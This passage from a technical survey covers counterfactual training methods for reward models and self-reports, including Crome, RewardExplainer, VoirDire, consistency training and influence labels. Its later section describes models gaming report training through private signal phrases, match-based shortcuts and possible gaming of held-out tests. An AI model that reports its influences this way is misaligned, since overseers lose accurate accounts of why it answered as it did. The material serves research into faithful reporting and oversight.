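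Crome then filters the pairs. A reward model trained only on the original data predicts the probability that one answer is better, and Crome keeps the pair if this prediction is more than 0.2 away from the label (1 or 0 for a preference, 0.5 for a tie). Before filtering, the new pairs are about 11 times the size of the original dataset. After filtering, the original and new pairs together are about 3.5 times the size of the original dataset.

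Let Δ be the first answer's score minus the second's. The reward model's probability that the first is better is σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). The loss for a pair is

- −log σ(Δ) if the first answer should win
- −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] if the label is a tie.

Training minimises the sum of the losses over all pairs. (The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, presumably a misprint, since that would reward large score differences.) If the first answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13 when it should win and 1.13 when the two should tie. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 in both cases, which is the minimum for a tie.

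The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, and reWordBench repeats the test after mostly harmless edits, such as paraphrases and extra punctuation.

| Accuracy | Original data only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, new pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
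| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome did no better on the kind of data it was trained on, but much better on other kinds of data. These results are for a version that reads both answers together and picks one. The version that scores each answer separately, the more common design in reinforcement learning, led RRM by an average of only 2.0 points on RewardBench and was 3.3 points less accurate on difficult chat questions.

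Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to harmful requests. The chosen answer was harmful in 39.4% of cases with Crome and 41.7% with RRM. They did not train a policy against Crome's scores. That would be a harder test, because training can expose weaknesses in the reward model that rarely show up among 32 samples.

A reward model can learn from the ties that two useless answers deserve equal scores and still favour bullet points in useful ones. The paper describes the model as learning to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. Some of what the model learns from ties does carry over to useful answers, since every version of Crome trained with them beat the version trained only on sensitivity pairs. Another way to make ties is to keep the original question and rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content but not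 its style. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

### When the rewriter mislabels an attribute

Srivastava and colleagues didn't test what happens if the rewriter treats a relevant attribute as irrelevant. The nearest evidence comes from replacing Gemini with a weaker rewriter, Gemma-3-27B. Crome's lead over RRM then fell by at least half, from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so the quality of the labels and rewrites must matter a good deal. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the remaining lead shows the strength of the method itself.

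The damage depends on the kind of error. If Gemini leaves a relevant attribute off its list, the reward model gets no extra training on it, but no pair trains the model to ignore it. A mistaken tie between two answers to the same question is worse. Suppose people prefer an answer with a safety warning in 90% of otherwise equal pairs. A rewriter then creates an equal number of new pairs by deleting the warning from answers, treats the deletion as a change of style, and labels each pair a tie. The loss is smallest when the reward model prefers the warning with a probability of 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. If the rewriter instead treats warnings as a defect and labels every version without one as better, the best probability is 45%, so the model slightly favors answers without warnings.

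Crome's filter can concentrate labeling errors. It drops pairs whose labels the first reward model already predicts, so when that model is right about a mislabeled pair, the filter keeps the pair. If 5% of the raw pairs had wrong labels and the filter kept all of them, they would make up 22% of the added pairs. Crome has other checks, such as scoring fluency, but a fluent rewrite can still have the wrong label. People should therefore read a sample of the pairs the filter keeps, because errors are likely to be more common there than in the raw data.

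Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, training on edited pairs recovers the attributes that determine quality, even when there are very many superficial features. The proof assumes that changing a relevant attribute leaves every superficial one unchanged. They acknowledge elsewhere that real rewrites often change both, for example when a clearer answer is also longer.

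### Adding and removing a suspected reason

While Crome starts from a list of what should matter, *RewardExplainer* starts from what a reward model already rewards. It trains a second model, the explainer, to compare a higher-scored and a lower-scored answer and generate possible reasons for the difference in score, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

A rewriter tests each reason by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scored answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower that one's. The explainer first learns from reasons written by GPT-4o, then proposes several sets of reasons for each pair of answers. Sets that pass both tests become preferred outputs, and an equal number that fail become rejected outputs. Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer to make the preferred outputs more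 likely relative to the rejected ones.

For one reward model, FsfairX, this training raised the share of reasons that passed both tests from 32% to 48% with Qwen3-4B as the explainer. GPT-4o's reasons passed 36% of the time. Across three reward models and three explainers, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed.

Results looked much better on another test, in which a judge model read one reason and both answers, then picked the answer that better fit the reason. With the trained explainer's reasons for FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scored answer 92% of the time, up from 74%. The gap between this 92% and the earlier 48% shows that a reason can often describe a real difference between two answers without accounting for the score.

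The 48% also needs a baseline, but the paper does not report how often a harmless edit would pass. If only the direction of the change counted and each edit moved the score up or down at random, a reason would pass both tests 25% of the time. A capable rewriter may also improve any text it edits, which would make reasons more likely to pass the first test.

The paper does check the quality of the rewrites. Two judge models gave scores from 1 to 10 to edits of 50 pairs of answers, based on whether each edit made the intended change and little else. When the rewriter was told which phrases showed the behaviour, its average scores were between 9.2 and 9.6. Without that help, removals scored 8.0 and 8.4. One judge was the model that wrote the rewrites, but the other gave similar scores.

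High scores did not rule out confounded edits. One user asked "Why can cattle fly?", and the explanation being tested was that one answer scored higher because it "directly answers the question before providing additional context". The lower-scored answer suggested that cattle have wings. To make it answer directly, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer more direct, but also added a clear, correct statement that the original lacked.

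*RewardExplainer* also uses the reasons to correct the reward model. GPT-4o inserts a suspected bias, such as padding, into the worse answer of a pair, and the reward model is trained to keep preferring the better answer. Training on these edited pairs raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7% on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficially attractive answers. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. Across the three reward models, ordinary data produced 60% to 71% as much improvement as the edited pairs.

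One of the six suspected biases is a preference for precise statements of uncertainty. In the paper's example, the rewriter adds "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, a figure with no basis in the prompt. A reward model should not favour such invented precision, but the rewriter adds these statements only to the worse answers in the training pairs, so the model could learn to penalise all stated uncertainty, including a justified "give or take two points". The paper reports no test of this. Adding pairs in which the better answer contains a well-founded margin of error would reduce the risk.

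### Calibrating a panel of judges

Edited pairs can also correct scores without retraining any model, as Shin and Sala do in VoirDire for panels of model judges. Judges may agree on a high score because the answer is good, or because they all give long answers higher scores. Shin and Sala prove that, in a simple model of such a panel, even unlimited scores on unedited answers can't distinguish the two cases.

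Here is an invented panel of two judges. Padding adds two points to judge A's score and one to judge B's:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Average | 2B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Same answer, padded | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Better answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging the two judges' scores ranks the padded answer first. Padding adds two points to judge A's score and one to judge B's, so doubling B's score and subtracting A's cancels the padding and ranks the better answer first. But if the better answer had also gained two points from A and one from B, the two answers would have identical scores, and no combination of the scores could separate them.

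VoirDire looks for such a combination automatically. The judges score each original and a rewrite that changes only a superficial attribute, such as formatting. For every two judges, the method multiplies their changes in score and averages the products over all pairs, which gives a matrix G. It first reduces the part of the scores that responds most to the rewrites. It then chooses weights w that maximise

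Var(w·x) / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²),

where x stands for the adjusted scores of one answer. The numerator is large if the weighted total distinguishes between answers. The first term below the line is large if the total reacts to the rewrites, and the second, whose strength ρ sets, discourages extreme weights.

The automatic checks that discard faulty rewrites matter here because, if a concise version omitted a key fact, the method would learn to discount the judges' response to facts.

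The panels contained 11 or 20 small open models. With 32 pairs for each kind of rewrite, VoirDire beat the best other way of combining scores on 11 of 12 datasets. When the panel predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews, the average error fell from 0.69 to 0.51 stars. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 60.5% to 65.8%. On the twelfth dataset, which concerned toxic comments, VoirDire was slightly worse (73.9% against 74.7%). On average, VoirDire reduced error by 7.4% on the six scoring tasks and gained 2.2 percentage points on the other six.

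Shin and Sala made the pairs without human labels, but for each dataset they started with 12 to 53 kinds of rewrite and used a human-labelled sample to choose the two to six that worked best. Part of the improvement may come from those labels. Fitting the judges' weights directly to the same sample would be a useful comparison.

In a separate test, adding decorative formatting to answers moved VoirDire's total by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.42 for the best earlier method. Calibrating on other kinds of formatting also protected the total against added references, nearly as well as calibrating on references did. This helps when nobody knows all of the judges' biases, but it also means the correction is not specific to the attribute a researcher chose and might suppress a response they wanted to keep.

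### Training a policy to ignore a cue

Consistency training applies invariance pairs to the policy. The model sees a question with and without a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B", and learns to respond alike. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on the same data:

- BCT trains the model to give its own answer from the version without the cue.
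- ACT makes the model's internal activity on the prompt with the cue resemble its activity without it.
- AttCT does the same for the model's attention.
- RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue.

Training used 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer placed before it. The researchers then tested the models on new questions, with the same kind of cue and with five kinds absent from training, such as a misleading argument or an earlier answer attributed to the model. The table shows how often a wrong cue won over the model on questions that it answered correctly without one:

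| | Gemma-2-2B, trained cue | Gemma-2-2B, new cues | Llama-3.1-8B, trained cue | Llama-3.1-8B, new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue but helped less on new kinds of cue. With BCT, Llama's overall figure stayed at 42%, but the model followed the planted earlier answer less often (58%, down from 75%) and the misleading argument more often (74%, up from 51%). RMCT leads on Gemma partly because the model tends to answer D, which makes it look resistant to cues that name other letters.

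Gupta and colleagues' main finding is that training weakened correct cues about as much as wrong ones, across all methods and both models. They took questions that the models got wrong without help and added a cue suggesting either the correct answer or a wrong one. Before training, Llama followed the correct cue 66% of the time and the wrong one 57%. After ACT, it followed them 18% and 15% of the time. The researchers hadn't planned in advance to compare the two kinds of cue, but they had predicted that every method would weaken correct cues, and every training run did.

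The training targets explain much of this. A model can meet the objectives of all four methods perfectly by ignoring the cue, and 80% of the training cues were wrong. Even when the cue was right, BCT's target was the answer the model had given without it. For Gemma, that answer was wrong in 144 of 239 such cases, so BCT trained the model to repeat a mistake when the user had suggested the right answer.

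A bare "I believe the answer is C" contains no evidence, so comparing right and wrong cues on questions the model can't answer may seem unfair. A model could still follow suggestions when it is unsure and resist them when it knows the answer. A second comparison therefore measured resistance to wrong cues on questions the model knew and acceptance of correct cues on questions it didn't. Training still reduced the following of correct cues more than the following of wrong ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 for most combinations of method and model.

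Better targets did not solve the problem. One variant of BCT used the model's own answer as the target if it was right, used the correct answer if only the cue was right, and dropped the other questions. The model kept more of its response to correct cues but resisted wrong ones less. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach, reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on prompts where half the cues are right. In earlier work, models trained this way still performed well when the cue was right.

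The effect of training also depended on the cue's position. ACT removed more than 90% of the influence of wrong cues placed before the question, as in training, but less than 10% when the same cue came at the end of the prompt. The researchers then reset a few attention heads, the components that pass the cue on to the answer, to their state without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, much as it did in the untrained models. Training therefore seems to weaken the cue's effect without removing the mechanism behind it.

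Both models are small and answered with a single letter. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before they answer, so larger reasoning models might learn to be more selective.

### Ignoring a feature or reporting it

The choice between the two kinds of training depends mainly on whether the feature should ever affect the decision. An applicant's religion should never affect a loan decision, so identical decisions on both versions are the right target. Reporting that religion had an influence would at best help the applicant appeal. A user's suggestion, however, is sometimes worth following. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly by itself. If its users' suggestions are right 80% of the time, always following them raises its accuracy to 80%. If the suggestions are right only 20% of the time, always following them lowers its accuracy to 20%. Consistency training teaches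 the model to ignore suggestions, so it helps users whose suggestions are usually wrong and hurts those whose suggestions are usually right.

Training a model to report the suggestion's influence, as CREDIT does, leaves its answers mostly unchanged and lets the user discount them. This works only if the user reads the report and has some idea how reliable the suggestion was, so it does little for decisions that no person reviews.

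A developer who wants both should first train the model to ignore the input features it should ignore, then compute new influence labels, because the training would make the old ones out of date. An auditor who tested ACT only with cues before the question would conclude that the problem was almost solved, so the test should include positions, wordings and kinds of cue that were absent from training.

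If a suggestion is sometimes right, a developer can also leave the model unchanged, run it with and without the suggestion, and show the user both answers when they differ. This doubles the compute needed for each question, but the user can see the suggestion's effect without relying on the model's own report of it.

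## The cost and error of labels produced during training

Running a model with and without a suggestion takes extra compute for every question it answers. With influence labels, the developer makes these comparisons only during training, and the trained model then reports influences without them. Before training on such labels, the developer should find out how much compute they take to produce, how many are wrong, how long they stay accurate, and whether the model could match them without reporting anything useful.

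### Counting the answers

Suppose a prompt contains m features that might have influenced the answer. Labelling them takes one answer to the full prompt and N answers to each of the m versions with one feature removed, or mN + 1 in total. With five features and four answers per version, that is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 answers, so a million prompts would need 21 million. If each answer is 500 tokens, the output alone would cost $52,500 at $5 per million tokens, the rate Reber and colleagues paid for GPT-4o in 2024.

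Using a random 1% of the prompts would require only 210,000 answers and cost $525. For measuring how often a feature matters, 10,000 prompts are enough to estimate the percentage to within about one point. Training depends more on how many prompts in the sample have answers that the feature changes. If a feature changes 2% of answers, 10,000 prompts yield about 200 such examples. Hase and Potts needed only 1,000 training questions for most of their datasets, but their cues were strong, changing about 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to exam questions. A smaller run with 800 training questions, which they estimate cost about $6.25, raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 0.47 to 0.82.

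The formula assumes that all the features are in the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues instead added one piece of information at a time, so the version without it was always the bare question, and they could reuse the same four answers to that question for every kind of information. Labelling four kinds for one question this way takes eight answers, four to the bare question and one with each kind of information added. Without reuse, it would take 20.

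Fewer repeats may also be enough. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on labels from one comparison answer per feature instead of four, its balanced accuracy was 0.83 rather than 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance. Labeling a prompt with five features then takes six answers instead of 21, so the same number of answers covers 3.5 times as many prompts.

Templates and deletions cost almost nothing to write, but rewriters cost more. Reber and colleagues paid $0.0024 per review for double rewriting in 2024. At that price, five features would cost $12,000 for a million prompts the length of those reviews, and $120 for the 1% sample. Double rewriting also requires more answers, because each feature needs its own second rewrite as the comparison. This brings the total to m(N + 1), or 25 answers per prompt in the example.

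### How often chance decides the label

Zhou and colleagues' rule labels a suggestion that the model followed "influential" if at most one of four runs without it gives the same answer, and "non-influential" if at least three do. Let q be the probability that the model gives that answer without the suggestion. The chance that exactly k of the four runs match is

P(k) = C(4, k) qᵏ(1 − q)⁴⁻ᵏ,

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of four. If q is one half, each of the 16 possible sequences of matches and non-matches is equally likely. One sequence has no matches and four have exactly one, so the label is "influential" with probability 5/16, or 31%. By symmetry, it is "non-influential" with the same probability. The remaining six sequences have two matches each, and the rule discards those cases, which make up 38%.

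The labels that survive on such a question are no better than a coin toss. The suggestion may have raised the chance of the answer from 50% to 90%, and a yes-or-no label can't express that. Here is what more runs or a stricter rule would do:

| Matches allowed for "influential" / needed for "non-influential" | q = 50%: influential | q = 50%: non-influential | q = 50%: discarded | q = 10%: influential |
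|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 runs: at most 1 / at least 3 | 31% | 31% | 38% | 95% |
| 4 runs: 0 / 4 | 6% | 6% | 88% | 66% |
| 8 runs: at most 2 / at least 6 | 14% | 14% | 71% | 96% |
| 16 runs: at most 4 / at least 12 | 4% | 4% | 92% | 98% |

More runs help on evenly split questions by discarding more cases, and on questions that lean one way they also correct errors. If q is 70%, the suggested answer is the model's usual one, yet 11% of the surviving labels are "influential" with four runs. With eight runs, the share falls to 2%. The stricter rule lowers it to 3% with only four runs, but discards about a third of the clear cases in the last column. The stricter rule is therefore a good choice when prompts are plentiful and influential examples are not too rare.

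The rule discarded only 1% to 6% of cases from Zhou and colleagues' trivia questions, so most were clear-cut. To estimate how stable the remaining labels were, the researchers simulated four new runs for each case, and 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same. That figure includes responses that didn't follow the suggestion, whose labels can't change. Among responses that followed it, about 95% of the labels stayed the same. These label changes limit the score any training can reach. On the responses that followed the suggestion, a model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score only 0.89 to 0.95 against the new ones.

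Repeated runs can't correct errors in comparing answers. In one of Zhou and colleagues' questions, the suggestion was "raindrops", and the model said "rain" in three of the four runs without the suggestion. The judge did not count "rain" as a match, so the suggestion was labeled "influential" although the model hardly needed it. Replacing exact text matching with a language model judge changed 3% to 4% of the training labels, so the choice of matching method matters about as much as sampling noise.

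### When harmless edits flip almost as many answers

A label can be repeatable and still attribute a changed answer to the wrong cause. In the medical test by Yang and colleagues, the gender swap changed about 137 of the 919 answers and the paraphrase changed about 130. If the gender swap only adds changes to those that any rewording would cause, gender accounts for about seven of the 137. A program that labelled gender "influential" in all 137 cases would then be wrong in about 95% of them, and running each version more often would not correct the error.

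That estimate applies to the total and can't be used to correct individual labels. The gender swap and the paraphrase may have flipped the same 130 questions, with gender responsible for the other seven. Or gender may have decided all 137 answers that changed when it was swapped, while the paraphrase flipped 130 other questions by shifting the emphasis. Both cases produce the same two flip rates, so comparing them bounds how much more the gender swap changes answers on average but doesn't identify the patients whose diagnosis depended on gender.

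Labeling individual prompts requires several matched paraphrases of each one. A developer could count a feature as influential only if the target edit changes the answer and none of three paraphrases does. If a question is so finely balanced that half of all small edits flip the answer, the chance that three independent paraphrases all leave it unchanged is one in eight, so the check would remove seven-eighths of the false labels on such questions. However, each feature then needs four edited versions with four runs each, so testing five features takes 81 answers instead of 21.

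Cues that name an answer are less exposed to this problem. Zhou and colleagues' rule requires the model to switch to the suggested answer, which a harmless rewording of an open-ended question will rarely cause. Cheah and colleagues count any change of decision, use one answer per version at temperature zero, and do not compare the result with that of a harmless edit. When inserting "secretly" changes an answer, the label correctly records that the insertion had an effect, but another adverb might have had the same effect. An explanation that attributes the decision to secrecy would then be rewarded even though it misleads the reader.

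### Labels that describe an older model

An influence label describes the model that produced it, so it can become wrong as training changes that model. Before CREDIT training, wrong suggestions turned 51% of one DeepSeek model's correct answers into wrong ones. After training, they turned 40%, so some of the old labels no longer applied. Zhou and colleagues therefore recomputed the labels for evaluation, but not for training. Hase and Potts also recompute them during training. Before each round, they run the model on both versions of each question and score its reasoning again. With 10,000 prompts and 21 answers each, six rounds would require 1.26 million answers.

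Cheah and colleagues computed their labels once and did not measure how far the models drifted. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the models' decisions moving towards the old labels, and they say the natural next experiment is to recompute the labels at every step.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that this may not always be necessary. The researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a cue, then trained the model to predict those changes, keeping the labels fixed throughout. A second part of the training objective penalised the model for departing from its original answers, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat. The researchers then checked its predictions against both the old labels and new ones computed from the trained model.

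On exam questions with hints, the model's predictions matched the new labels 88% of the time and the old labels 78.5% of the time, even though it had trained only on the old ones. Where the two sets disagreed, its predictions matched the new labels, which describe its current behaviour, in 79% of cases. That figure was 82% for moral judgments of Reddit stories and 63% for predicting whether a user's stated role would change a refusal. Another copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the new labels predicted the new behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the new behaviour was not simply easier to predict.

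The model's explanations also tracked changes in its behaviour caused by other training. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without any labels about influence. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint on 90.5% of those questions and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. In four further tests with more ordinary training data, including warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic, the explanations again matched the model's current behaviour better than its original behaviour.

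This may happen partly for the same reason as the results of Li and colleagues, which is that the model can ignore the hint and answer the question again with whatever it now knows. When Guo and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, shifts in its answer and its explanation were strongly correlated (0.89), which gives some support to the idea that the two share computation. A report that only names a source, like CREDIT's last line, doesn't require the model to work out the other answer, so it might not stay up to date in the same way.

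The effect also depends on how the model is trained. Without the penalty for drifting, the explanations matched the old labels better than the new ones. Guo and colleagues mostly retrained all of the model's weights. When they used LoRA, which needs less compute and trains only a small set of added weights, the effect appeared only when that set was fairly large, at a rank of 96 or more. Zhou and colleagues used a rank of 64, and Hase and Potts used 32, so their models probably would not learn to track their own changes from fixed labels.

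It is also unclear how closely the labels must match the model's current behaviour. When Guo and colleagues corrupted some labels at every step, the explanations tracked current behaviour if at least 70% of the labels were right, but accuracy collapsed when 60% or fewer were. Yet labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen3-8B's on only 53% of examples, lowered the match with current behaviour from 88% to 69% without removing the effect. The experiment with corrupted labels used larger training steps, which may explain the difference. In another test, however, larger steps strengthened the effect even though the model drifted further. This contradicts the researchers' hypothesis that close agreement is what matters, and they leave the contradiction unresolved.

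Fixed labels therefore seem acceptable for training if the developer limits the drift and measures it. Recomputing the labels for 500 prompts takes 10,500 answers, which is few enough to collect after every round. Evaluation always needs new labels. On the exam questions, the old ones would have understated the model's accuracy by almost ten points, and without the penalty they would have overstated it.

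### Satisfying the label without informing an overseer

A model's reports can agree with the labels and still be of little use to a reader. A report may mention the feature without disclosing that it mattered, as in the explanation that worked in the word "tutorially". The problem could also arise when a second model judges the explanation. Suppose the trained model happens to write "on balance" more often when a cue has influenced it, and the judge predicts better by treating the phrase as a sign of influence. Training would then reinforce the phrase, and a human reader would learn nothing from it. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by using a simulator that isn't trained alongside the model, so the two can't develop a code together, but the model could still find phrases that the simulator responds to.

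A model can also learn a shortcut, such as saying that a suggestion influenced its answer whenever the two match. On wrong suggestions, this rule scored 0.94 to 0.99 when applied to answers from the three main models that Zhou and colleagues trained, at least as high as the models' own reports. On correct suggestions, it scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, whose own reports scored 0.72 to 0.83. A test that used only wrong suggestions would therefore have made the shortcut look at least as good as real reporting.

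Yes-or-no labels also train a model to sound certain. After CREDIT, all 50 sampled false credits from Qwen3-8B ended with the sentence "I would not have given this answer without it", and all 50 sampled omissions read "none". Users cannot tell these errors from correct reports, even though errors were more common when the model's own answer was unstable. A developer could use the comparison runs to train graded reports instead, such as "I would probably have given this answer anyway".

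Edits held out of training can expose habits that depend on the training edits. For example, a model that had only learned to mention Stanford professors would do badly on the other cues that Hase and Potts kept for testing. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B on suggestions alone, and it failed in this way when the influence came from a tool.

New cues won't reveal every shortcut, because the matching rule works on any cue, even an unfamiliar one, that names an answer the model would rarely give by itself. The held-out set should therefore include correct suggestions that the model doesn't need, and irrelevant text that names no answer. To catch private signals, people who haven't seen the comparison runs should read the explanation and predict what the model would have answered without the feature. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether users act on the reports.

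A low score on held-out edits shows that the model's reports are unreliable for that kind of edit, though the model may be gaming the test or may have failed to generalise. The held-out set also loses its value if the developer uses it to make decisions. Zhou and colleagues selected one DeepSeek model partly by comparing untrained models on their test questions, so they treat that model's results on two other question sets as cleaner evidence.

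### An acceptance checklist

The first five conditions in this table concern the labels, and a developer can check them before training. The last four concern the trained model. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and developers should tighten them where a wrong report could do serious harm. CREDIT's labels for user suggestions roughly meet the condition on repeatability, but Qwen3-8B fails the condition on held-out edits because of its low score on notes in the system prompt.

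| Condition | How to measure it | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| The edits are clean | Read 100 edited prompts | At least 95 change only the target feature |
| The program compares answers correctly | Have a person check 100 of its decisions | At least 95 are right |
| The labels are repeatable | Run 500 cases again, excluding those whose label can't change | At least 95% of labels stay the same |
| The flips are specific to the feature | Compare flip rates for the target edit and matched paraphrases | The paraphrase rate is at most a fifth of the target rate |
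| Both labels are common enough | Count the training examples | Each label makes up at least a third |
| The labels are up to date | Recompute 500 after each round of training | At least 90% stay the same; otherwise relabel |
| The reports reveal more than a match | Score only responses that match the cue, using new labels | Balanced accuracy is at least 0.75 |
| The reports transfer | Score held-out kinds, wordings and positions of cue separately | Each score is within 0.1 of the score on training cues |
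| The reports help a reader | Have people predict the answer without the feature, with and without the report | The report raises their accuracy by at least 10 points |
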